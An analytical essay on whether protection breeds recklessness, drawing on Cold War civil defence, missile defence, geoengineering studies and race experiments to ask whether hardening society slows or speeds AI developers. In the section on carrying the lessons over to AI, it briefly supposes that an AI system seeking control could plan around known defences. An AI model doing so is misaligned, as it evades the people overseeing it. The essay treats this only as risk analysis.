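During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy asked his advisers what would happen if he invaded Cuba and 10 or 15 missiles hit the United States in response. The transcript, *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, records that he also asked whether the government could evacuate the cities within range before invading. Steuart Pittman, who ran civil defence, had shelter spaces for 40 million of the 92 million people in the area. He answered that the only protection from fallout was in the cities, so people who left would have little or none.

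Kennedy plainly saw protection as relevant to a more dangerous option, but he was already considering the invasion without that protection, and he never ordered it. Good rural shelters would have removed one objection out of many, and we can't tell from the transcript how much that objection mattered to him.

The Soviet programme is a better test because the Soviets built much more. Samuel Huntington, then on the White House staff, summarised an intelligence study of it in the National Security Council's *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (October 1977). According to the study, the Soviet Union had 117,000 full-time civil defence workers and blast shelters for about 110,000 leaders. The analysts also estimated how the effects of 2,200 American weapons aimed at economic targets would vary with the time the Soviets had to prepare.

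| Time to prepare | Soviet deaths | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million | 120 million |
| Less than 24 hours | Over 50 million | Over 100 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million | 50 million |
| Over 7 days | 5–10 million | 20 million |

The study nevertheless concluded that these defences would "not embolden" Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack, because they had too many doubts about how well evacuation would work and nothing could save their industry. The CIA's later assessment, *Soviet Civil Defense*, found that the Soviets believed they had an advantage over the United States but would base crisis decisions on many other political and military factors. American analysts inferred all this from outside, but the Soviets' conduct fits their view. A government that meant to exploit its evacuation plans would have had to empty its cities first,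 and neither superpower did so in any crisis.

Kahn had given a similar answer in 1962. He wrote that two countries with strong defences would each be too unsure of those defences to risk provoking the other. Leaders can't test beforehand whether their shelters would work in a nuclear war.

Defenders of shelters could also argue that shelters would save lives even if they made war more likely. At the midpoint of each range in the table, a week's preparation cuts Soviet deaths from 60 million to 7.5 million, so war would have to become eight times as likely to cancel the saving. But shelters in Russia protect only Russians, so they could lower expected deaths there while raising them elsewhere. If the chance of war rose by just a tenth, expected deaths in America and in neutral countries would rise by a tenth too.

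Switzerland went furthest in building shelters. It required them in new buildings, and by the 1980s more than 80% of the population had access to one, according to The National Interest's *America's Nuclear War Survival Plan if Russia Attacked*. Over the same decades, the Swiss stayed neutral and gave up their option of building nuclear weapons. So a country can shelter most of its people without becoming reckless, although a neutral country with no nuclear weapons had little opportunity to be reckless.

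Americans had little protection that could have encouraged recklessness. The 1979 congressional study found that no one thought the United States had an effective civil defence. Defenders of civil defence are therefore right that shelters never visibly changed a leader's behaviour in a crisis, but the American record provides little evidence of what effective shelters would have done.

### Did adversaries react?

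The evidence that defences provoke adversaries is stronger. In the mid-1960s American planners justified developing MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads each aimed at a different target, partly as a hedge against a large Soviet ABM system. The Soviets built only a small one, but by 1968 American planners had assigned more than 100 missiles to destroy it, according to *The Protection Paradox*, a 2004 article by Hans Kristensen and two colleagues. Britain had so few missiles that even 100 interceptors might have saved Moscow from them, so it spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a programme to get its warheads past the defence with decoys.

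MIRVs fit McNamara's account less neatly. The 1972 treaty kept missile defences tiny, yet the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet number grew even faster. The political scientist Ted Greenwood, who studied the American decision, found that different groups in the government wanted MIRVs for different reasons, including the number of targets a single missile could hit. Missile defence probably hastened the arrival of MIRVs, but they remained after the treaty limited those defences.

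The Soviet response to SDI was milder than many people feared. Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet records of the period, found that the programme prompted some weapons projects but no large build-up, because Soviet experts concluded that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. SDI did hinder disarmament. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing their nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed when Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory. A few months later he dropped that condition for a deal on medium-range missiles, and the two leaders signed a treaty abolishing those missiles in 1987.

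An adversary can offset civil defence too, by changing its targets, even if the people being protected do nothing reckless. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated in 1978 that evacuation might hold Soviet deaths to 25–35 million. About 50 million would die if American forces attacked the evacuees, and using reserve weapons and ground-level explosions as well could raise that to 70–85 million. If we assume that an attack on unprepared cities would have killed 100 million and that evacuation would cut this to 30 million, the offset ratio would be about 0.3 if American forces attacked the evacuees, and between 0.6 and 0.8 if they also used reserve weapons and ground-level explosions.

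### Was the public lulled?

Kennedy's Berlin speech had the opposite effect, and its talk of bomb shelters made war seem real. *American Heritage* quotes the *New York Times* columnist James Reston, who wrote that the president had scared "the daylights out of people", and a Chicago housewife who said the talk of shelters was the worst part.

National drills also turned some people against the policy. From 1954 the government held an annual exercise, Operation Alert, that required people in many cities to take cover. In 1955 New York police arrested about two dozen pacifists, including the Catholic activist Dorothy Day, for staying outside. By 1960 hundreds refused to take cover. Kennedy introduced the last exercise, in April 1961, with a broadcast assuring Americans that "We do not expect war" (Kennedy 1961, *Remarks Recorded for Broadcast During the Annual Civil Defense Exercises*).

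In surveys from the 1960s, between 82% and 87% of Americans favoured community shelters, but studies found preparations in only 1–2% of homes. In an early-1960s survey that Gizmodo describes, 75% would have accepted a free shelter from the government, and 67% thought shelters cost more than most families could afford. About a third agreed that the fate of the world was up to God and that people couldn't protect themselves. Ignorance wasn't the main obstacle, since Pomeroy's *Information Level* reports that over two-thirds of 1,434 Americans surveyed in 1963 had come across films, programmes or articles about nuclear war or shelters. These answers suggest that expense and fatalism deterred people more than complacency did. They don't show whether owning a shelter made a family more willing to support a confrontation, as the lulling argument requires.

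Something similar happened in 1982, when officials' talk of surviving a nuclear war helped the campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons draw about a million people to a rally in New York. SDI better fits the argument that protection lulls people. Reagan offered to make the weapons useless without asking the public to prepare for an attack, and the historian Frances FitzGerald argued that SDI appealed to the White House partly as an answer to the freeze campaign. The campaign weakened afterwards, although the return of arms talks in 1985 would also have calmed people. People may find it easier to forget the danger when experts promise to protect them from orbit than when they have to practise protecting themselves, which seems to remind them of it.

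### Golden Dome

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and began a missile defence aimed mainly at North Korea. It grew to include 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against those countries as well, with interceptors in orbit, and later named it Golden Dome. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready by the end of his term. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone might cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

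Kent's cost problem has returned, and it is worse for interceptors in orbit. An interceptor in low orbit is out of range of any given launch site most of the time. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute calculated in 2025 that the United States would need about 950 in orbit to be sure of having one in range of a single missile as it took off. Two missiles launched together from the same area would require about 1,900.

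Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome deeply destabilising in May 2025. Their own weapons programmes are harder to interpret because they began earlier. The two governments may have been reacting to defences they expected, or they may have wanted the weapons anyway. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone as answers to American missile defence, and China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2019 and 2025, to about 600 warheads. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads expired in February 2026, so no agreement now prevents Russia or China from responding to Golden Dome with more warheads.

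### What carries over to AI

McNamara's central argument against missile defence doesn't apply to resilience investment. Missile defence was dangerous because each side deterred the other by threatening its population, and defences weakened that threat. No AI developer holds back because a rival threatens to kill its country's people. When a hospital installs backup systems, no foreign company or government becomes less secure, so none has a reason to respond by building a more dangerous model.

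The nearest AI equivalent to a missile shield would be an AI company's data centre that is too well protected to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage data centres. If they are right, the owner of such a well-protected data centre could ignore the threat. Ordinary resilience work on hospitals and water companies does not weaken deterrence in this way.

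Rival developers can still react to each other's pace, as in the race models, but they would be responding to a rival's acceleration and not to the hardening itself. How governments describe the protection could matter, because a rival that hears preparation described as a way to win has more reason to hurry than one that hears it described as insurance. Jackson takes civil defence as one of his models for AI resilience, but his competitive argument for resilience is closer to Kahn's case for shelters than to Kennedy's description of them as insurance.

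Attackers also adapt to defences. Criminals who find hospitals well defended may attack schools instead or use better AI models, much as American planners could have targeted evacuees. An AI system seeking control could plan around any defences it knew about. Estimates of what hardening will achieve should allow for this adaptation, even if no developer changes its behaviour.

Protection didn't visibly make Cold War leaders reckless, but this reassuring part of the record is the hardest to apply to AI development. Leaders couldn't test their shelters and stood to lose their cities if they were wrong, whereas a developer can at least test cyber defences. A developer also decides many times a year whether to spend a few more weeks on testing, rather than facing a single choice between war and peace. A little extra confidence could shorten each of those delays without anything that looked like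 a crisis.

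## Whether AI developers' pace responds to society's defences

Better defences can shorten developers' safety delays only if developers already delay for safety. A sceptic could argue that they hardly delay at all, because of competition. If so, strengthening society's defences reduces harm without speeding up AI development.

### The argument that there is nothing to erode

On this view, a company's pace depends on when its next data centre opens, how much investors will provide and what its rivals are about to release. A hospital installing backup systems affects none of these. Idle chips lose money, and a company that waits can soon fall behind. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even Trammell, whose model produces large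 offsets only where developers' restraint is large, guessed in 2024 that they had little restraint.

UChicago Harris (2026) summarises a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and as more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. A firm may keep racing even when it expects racing to leave it worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt it even if it dropped out.

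Suppose a rival will race whatever happens, creating a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100 units. A firm that stays out expects to lose 30. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 40%, but in the other 60% of cases the firm has an even chance of a prize worth 50. It expects to lose 40 and win 15, a net loss of 25, which is less than 30, so it joins. Now suppose hardening halves the loss from a catastrophe. The firm would expect to lose 15 by staying out and 5 by joining, so it still joins, and no added risk-taking offsets the benefit of hardening.

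*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expected losses.

But the Chicago model also shows that a firm that can't get more chips can still take chips and staff away from safety work, which the sceptics leave out. Anthropic did the reverse in November 2026, when it moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security and related work, according to a TechCrunch report that appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It could move them back. In the Chicago model, rivalry can also slow development, because competitors should slow down when one company credibly commits to doing so.

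### How players responded when the risk changed

There is little direct evidence on how people trade speed against risk in a race, and some of the best comes from an experimental game. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. They paired players, each of whom ran a company in a technological race.

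Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

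Lowering that maximum works like a protection because it makes the same reckless play less dangerous. The last column is the product of the other two, a rough estimate of the risk a typical player ran.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Average share of Unsafe choices | Implied risk for a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 6.4% |

Players chose Unsafe about as often at 60% as at 90%. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance and expected a difference. At 10%, players were somewhat more reckless. If they had played at 10% as they did at 60%, the implied risk would have been 5.6% instead of 6.4%, so the offset ratio is only about 0.03.

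That is good news for hardening as far as the setback itself is concerned. But players at 10% chose Unsafe about 15% more often than players at 60%, so any other danger that grew with Unsafe choices, and that the lower maximum did nothing to reduce, would have grown by about 15%. In the earlier example of a resilience programme, a rise of 11% was enough to make takeover more likely than before.

The 15% figure is weakly supported. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% of players in the 60% version. After the researchers controlled for nationality and other differences, the effect of the maximum on later rounds was no longer statistically significant.

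The rival's last move predicted behaviour much better. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly 2.4 times as high after a rival had chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only when both players had just chosen Safe, and even that result depended on whether the analysis included each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead chose it more often.

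The rules also gave players a strong reason to ignore the risk. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win outright and could expect about 99 units when the maximum risk was 90%, or 109 when it was 10%. When a half-step lead wins the whole prize, even a large change in risk hardly affects whether players choose Unsafe. Sceptics think AI development is like this, but if second place is also worth a lot, as Jackson argues, developers should be more sensitive to risk than these players were.

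Developers differ from the players in two other ways. The setback fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas hardening mostly protects people outside the company, so a developer has less reason to respond. But developers could also respond more than the players did, because they can pay specialists to work out how much risk their rivals and the public now face, while players had two minutes to make each decision and a few pounds at stake.

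### Pacing behind a safety threshold

Preparedness might even slow developers down. Fudenberg and Koh show how in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). In their model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (maximum speed). A safety threshold advances at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1, which the firms can't affect. The threshold can represent the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness. Nothing goes wrong while both firms stay at or below it. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both face a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

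Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster beyond the threshold is a constant λ per unit of time. If both firms start at the threshold, there are three possibilities.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
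- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

A pacing firm keeps level with the threshold, so it moves at speed g and gives up a speed of 1 − g by not racing. When preparedness improves quickly, this loss is small, which makes pacing easier to sustain. The table shows the results for α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.6.

| Speed of preparedness (g) | Racing only if λ is below | Pacing only if λ is above | What the firms do | Their speed |
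|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Race | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Race or pace | 1 or 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pace | 0.8 |

Speeding up preparedness from 0.3 to 0.5 can halve the firms' speed, because it gives them a safe pace worth keeping to. Speeding it up again, from 0.5 to 0.8, makes firms that were already pacing go faster. They use up the whole improvement, as Trammell's developer might, but they stay at the threshold and the risk of disaster stays at zero. (If the danger starts near zero and grows steadily with distance beyond the threshold, racing can survive however fast preparedness improves.)

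In this model, a steady programme of patching increases g because it keeps raising the level of capability that society can handle. A single large hardening measure raises that threshold only once, and pacing firms race until they reach it. At g = 0.8, an improvement worth one unit of capability lets them race for five units of time.

Other measures, perhaps including good recovery plans, leave the threshold where it is and reduce the chance of disaster beyond it. At g = 0.5, lowering λ from 1.2 to 0.4 makes pacing unsustainable instead of racing. The firms double their speed, and the risk rises from zero to 0.4 per unit of time. So protection that works completely up to some level of capability tends to support pacing, while protection that only lowers the risk beyond that level tends to undermine it. Most real hardening provides some of both kinds of protection.

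Fudenberg and Koh's model has only one threshold, which is the main obstacle to applying their result to AI takeover. Suppose cyber defences and alignment research both advance at 0.5 per period, and new funding raises the rate for cyber defences to 0.8. Firms that pace themselves by cyber defences will pull ahead of alignment research by 0.3 every period, while firms that pace themselves by alignment research won't speed up. The model can't be used to determine which threshold a real company would watch.

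Pacing also depends on whether each firm can see what the other is doing. If a company can hide its progress until it deploys a model, a firm that breaks an agreement gains a head start of 1 − g times the delay before its progress is visible. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the head start is three months of progress at full speed. A long enough delay can make pacing impossible to sustain at moderate levels of risk. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and by the end of November Amodei reported that the work had begun.

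### Which releases wait for defenders

Developers' safety rules contain clauses about rivals and, less obviously, about outside defences. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases the safeguards a model needs on its capabilities. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Both clauses fit the sceptics' view that developers set their limits according to what rivals do.

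OpenAI's definitions link its safeguards to outside defences. A model could reach the "High" level of hacking ability in several ways, one of which was to automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". As ordinary targets become harder, a model needs more skill to count as High, so widespread patching could exempt a model from safeguards it would otherwise need. This may matter little in practice, because OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Models' scores in hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November.

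Release decisions in 2026 depended much more openly on outside defences. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected organisations so they could repair their systems. It did not plan to make the model generally available, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*.

OpenAI disagreed with limiting such models to a very small number of partners, since attackers would not wait. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), also from April, instead describes tiers of access, in which users of more powerful or permissive models must accept more vetting and monitoring. Small hospitals and water companies, which couldn't run such models themselves, would get help through security firms.

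OpenAI called this approach "controlled acceleration", which in the plan means getting advanced models to trusted defenders quickly while keeping safeguards in place. The phrase refers to who gets access and how soon, not to how fast OpenAI trains its next model, though out of context it sounds like an admission that better defences allow faster development.

The company's later phrase, "defender's window", also concerns timing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used it in *The Defender’s Window* after the Hugging Face break-in. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defined it as a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wanted defenders to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could easily get the same capabilities. The idea gives a developer a reason to urge defenders to act quickly, and arguably to delay general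 release so that they keep their advantage for longer. OpenAI listed pacing frontier development as a separate aim, so at least in public it presents defence and restraint as complementary.

It is more likely that powerful models prompted these hardening programmes than that the programmes encouraged the models, but a researcher who saw both arrive together could easily conclude the reverse. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI published a post on the critical capabilities and safeguards of its forthcoming Astra model. Two days later, according to the list of posts on its *Security* page, it announced help for "frontline defenders". It has since committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months.

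A developer that waits for defenders before releasing a model will release it sooner if they work faster. Suppose a new model can exploit 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix 100 a week. A developer that holds the model back until only 100 remain will wait nine weeks. If a resilience programme doubles the rate of repair, the developer will wait four and a half weeks. The public will face the same 100 flaws on release day as it would have without the programme, so the only benefit it gets is an earlier release. Few people would object to this if hacking were the only danger.

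### Delays in training

Developers can hold back at several points between planning a model and selling it, and they give different reasons at each point. In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which better defences would not change. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, and better defences could limit the damage from another one. He said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so the extra time would have achieved little. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

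In November, Amodei still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but he announced several voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

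| What the developer held back | Reason it gave | Would stronger outside defences remove the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability | Largely, once others have fixed the flaws it can find |
| OpenAI's most permissive cyber models | Misuse by attackers | Partly |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Filters against misuse need to improve | Partly, because misuse would do less harm |
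| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Security of the weights and alignment | Hardly, though stolen weights would do less harm |
| Use of new Anthropic models for AI research | Time to study each model first | No |

Developers' restraint in releasing models therefore depends a good deal on how well protected everyone else is, and their restraint in training models depends on it much less. This is reassuring about AI takeover, because that danger comes mainly from training more capable systems and using them to build their successors. But early release can also speed up training, because a company that releases a model three months early starts collecting revenue three months sooner and can spend it on more chips.

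The reasons a company gives may not be the real causes of its decisions. Lotz points out that the November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic also gave up other work those staff could have done when it moved more than 100 technical employees, which counts in its favour.

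Anthropic says its example leads other companies to improve their safety practices, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the broader criticism that Anthropic's example also leads them to race towards superintelligence. The Chicago model offers a less suspicious explanation of why a company might race while calling for limits. A firm that would like to go more slowly would lose too much by doing so alone, so it has a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone.

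Nobody has yet separated these explanations, but someone could test whether defences affect pace. Suppose defenders make great progress against hacking over a year and very little against engineered viruses. If developers respond to outside defences, they should release hacking abilities sooner and more widely, while staying as careful as before with biology. If both change together, competition or money is the more likely cause.

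### How much restraint there is to lose

The six-week delay will probably set progress back by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

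Lifland expects waiting periods to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait for as long as AI was taking over AI research, that would delay full automation of the research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. On generous assumptions, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain.

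They also set an upper limit on risk compensation, since a reassured developer can't give up more delay than it has accepted. The last column of the table shows how much faster development would have to be to reach the dangerous systems without the restraint, assuming they are two years away with it.

| Restraint | Longest estimated delay | Rise in pace if developers dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Under 1% |
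| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 4 weeks | About 4% |
| 60–90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 17–26% |

If takeover risk rises in proportion to pace, giving up either of Anthropic's current measures would raise the risk by less than the 11% that cancelled the benefit in the earlier example. Giving up the longer waiting period would raise it by more than 11%.

The sceptics were therefore mostly right about 2024 and are still largely right about training. But restraint has grown since then. Developers now withhold some of their most capable models from general release, so hardening could now affect their release decisions. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in favour of pacing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of several rival companies voiced support for the idea after Amodei's September essay. This does not mean that AI is advancing more slowly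 than in 2024, since restraint can grow even while developers speed up.

If AI developers do slow down, they will have more room to speed up again in response to better defences. Lifland thinks the present steps are far too small and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. Once such a slowdown was in place, convincing defences could tempt companies or governments to relax it.

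But the longer waiting period is still only a proposal. Hardening could do more harm by preventing it from becoming law than by leading Anthropic to shorten a delay worth two or three days. That depends less on developers than on whether voters and legislators still want limits once they feel protected.

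## Whether protection weakens public and political support for prevention

Climate researchers have long worried that people will stop supporting limits on pollution once they feel protected from its effects. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice president, called faith in adaptation a kind of laziness. About twenty years later he said he had been wrong, and that countries had to both adapt and cut emissions.

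By then the worry had moved to geoengineering, which means altering the climate on a large scale to offset warming. Solar geoengineering would reflect a little sunlight back into space, probably by spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, as a large volcano does. It is tempting because it looks cheap. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, cite engineering estimates of $10–20 billion a year for a full-scale programme, compared with roughly $1 trillion a year to tackle the underlying problem. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the air and go on acidifying the oceans. The reflective particles last only a year or two, so if the spraying stopped, decades of hidden warming would arrive quickly, which researchers call a termination shock.

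If a cheap, incomplete remedy makes people less willing to cut emissions, hardening might also reduce support for AI regulation.

### What people do when they hear about geoengineering

*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, reported one of the first large tests. About 3,000 people in the United States and England each read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter emission limits; in another, they called for investment in geoengineering; the third was about who should pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same alarming article about how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. People who had read about geoengineering were about 0.13 standard deviations more concerned about climate change than people who had read about traffic lights. The difference is small, but critics of geoengineering had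 feared that hearing about it would reduce concern.

The average combines opposite shifts in two groups. Among people with pro-business, hierarchical values, those who had read about geoengineering found the alarming article more convincing than those who had read about emission limits. Among people with egalitarian values, reading about geoengineering made the article less convincing by about as much. Many of the people most likely to campaign for limits are in the egalitarian group. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the geoengineering story was unrealistic because the scientists in it presented the technology as more effective than stricter limits.

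People can say they care about climate change without acting on it, so Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, measured what people spent. They gave 658 Germans €10 each, to keep or to spend on carbon offsets at €1 each. People who had read a text about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average, those who had read a longer one bought 4.2, and those who had read about both climate change and solar geoengineering bought 4.6. These raw differences could have been due to chance. After controlling for attitudes, education and other factors, the researchers estimated that reading about geoengineering increased purchases by about 0.8 offsets.

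Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among people who had read about geoengineering and 65.5% among people who hadn't. Again the raw difference wasn't statistically significant, but the 3.5-point difference after adding controls was. Nearly all of it came from people with egalitarian or communitarian values, whereas the people won over in the experiment by Kahan and colleagues had the opposite values.

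Both positive results could be distorted because some of the controls were answers that people gave after reading about geoengineering, and the reading may have changed those answers too. The two studies are therefore good evidence that support didn't fall much, but weaker evidence that it rose.

Later, larger experiments mostly found no effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, recruited 2,500 Americans for a study of "current topics" and placed the climate text among others on abortion and gene editing to disguise the study's purpose. Among the 2,284 participants who passed attention and comprehension checks, they measured donations to climate charities from money they had just earned, clicks on petitions, support for a carbon tax and intentions to cut emissions. Reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect, and further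 tests gave evidence against a meaningfully large one.

For *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner showed about 340,000 Facebook users advertisements for an American environmental group. In one comparison, 1.61% of people liked the group's page after an advertisement that mentioned solar geoengineering as part of "rational policy", and 1.76% did after one that mentioned clean technology instead. Differences like this were too small to distinguish from chance, except when the messages or the people in them were extreme. Liking a page is a very small commitment, but *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* used a group game with more at stake and also found no evidence that the option of geoengineering reduced efforts to cut emissions.

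### Why some remedies alarm people and others reassure them

A drastic response to a problem can suggest that the problem is serious. In the German experiment, 42% of the people who read about solar geoengineering said it had made them more alarmed about climate change, and 3% said it had made them less alarmed. But people whose alarm hadn't changed also bought extra offsets, so alarm about the climate can't fully explain the increase. Merk and colleagues think many people were frightened of geoengineering itself and wanted to make it unnecessary.

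An experiment with 2,509 Americans in April 2024 fits that explanation. After a balanced description of solar geoengineering, people expected more strongly (by 0.20 standard deviations) that, without emission cuts, the world would resort to unproven technologies with harmful consequences. They were also less confident (by 0.14) that technology could solve climate change without large cuts. Their support for climate policies hardly changed, which suggests that attitudes to policy are harder to shift than perceptions of danger.

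In a 2019 experiment, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that support for cutting emissions fell most clearly when the description participants read was very optimistic and implied that people wouldn't need to do much more. A politician who wants to avoid regulation will prefer that version, so experiments that use balanced descriptions may miss the effect critics have in mind.

Carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, sounds less frightening than spraying sulphur dioxide. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues had 984 American adults read about various carbon removal methods. According to EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reading about machines that capture carbon from the air, or power plants that burn crops and bury the carbon, made climate change seem less threatening. People who felt less threatened supported climate policies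 less. The pattern appeared across the political spectrum and was strongest among conservatives. Reading about planting trees didn't have this effect.

This is the best experimental evidence for the worry, but it is indirect. The researchers could randomly assign the texts but not how threatened people felt, so something else about the people who felt safer might explain part of their lower support. The same team later ran two more experiments, with mixed results. CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* gives the overall conclusion in its title.

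Ordinary adaptation seems to weaken support for cutting emissions even less. In 2015 Amanda Carrico and colleagues gave Americans an article about an irrigation technology, presented in different versions as a way to save water, cut emissions or protect against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher priority than moderates in the other groups. A second experiment, about air conditioning in public buildings, did not repeat that result, but neither experiment found that talk of adaptation reduced support for cutting emissions. In New Zealand, Laurel Evans and colleagues found that people became more willing to cut their own emissions after considering how their area would have to adapt, perhaps because the danger then felt closer.

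### When protection makes prevention less valuable

If people did want less prevention after hearing about a protection, that could be a sensible response. Gui and Dai (2026) explain in *Power Couple?*, in their summary of the research, that economists usually start by treating adaptation and emission cuts as substitutes. If adapting is cheap, each tonne of carbon does less harm, so avoiding it is worth less.

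But some protections make prevention more valuable. The value of avoiding one more tonne of emissions is the damage that tonne would add. An adaptation that reduces this added damage is a substitute for prevention, and one that increases it is a complement. Suppose a coastal town could either raise its houses on stilts, which halves flood damage at any sea level, or build a sea wall that prevents all flood damage until the sea has risen by one metre and is useless after that.

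| Rise in sea level | Yearly damage, no protection | With stilts | With a sea wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | $60 million | $30 million | $0 |
| 1 m | $100 million | $50 million | $0 |
| 1.5 m | $120 million | $60 million | $120 million |
| Gain from keeping the rise to 1 m instead of 1.5 m | $20 million | $10 million | $120 million |

Stilts halve the town's reason to care about emissions, while the wall makes it six times as strong because the town now has something to lose if the sea rises over it. The same distinction applies to firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where protection up to a threshold supports restraint and protection beyond it undermines restraint.

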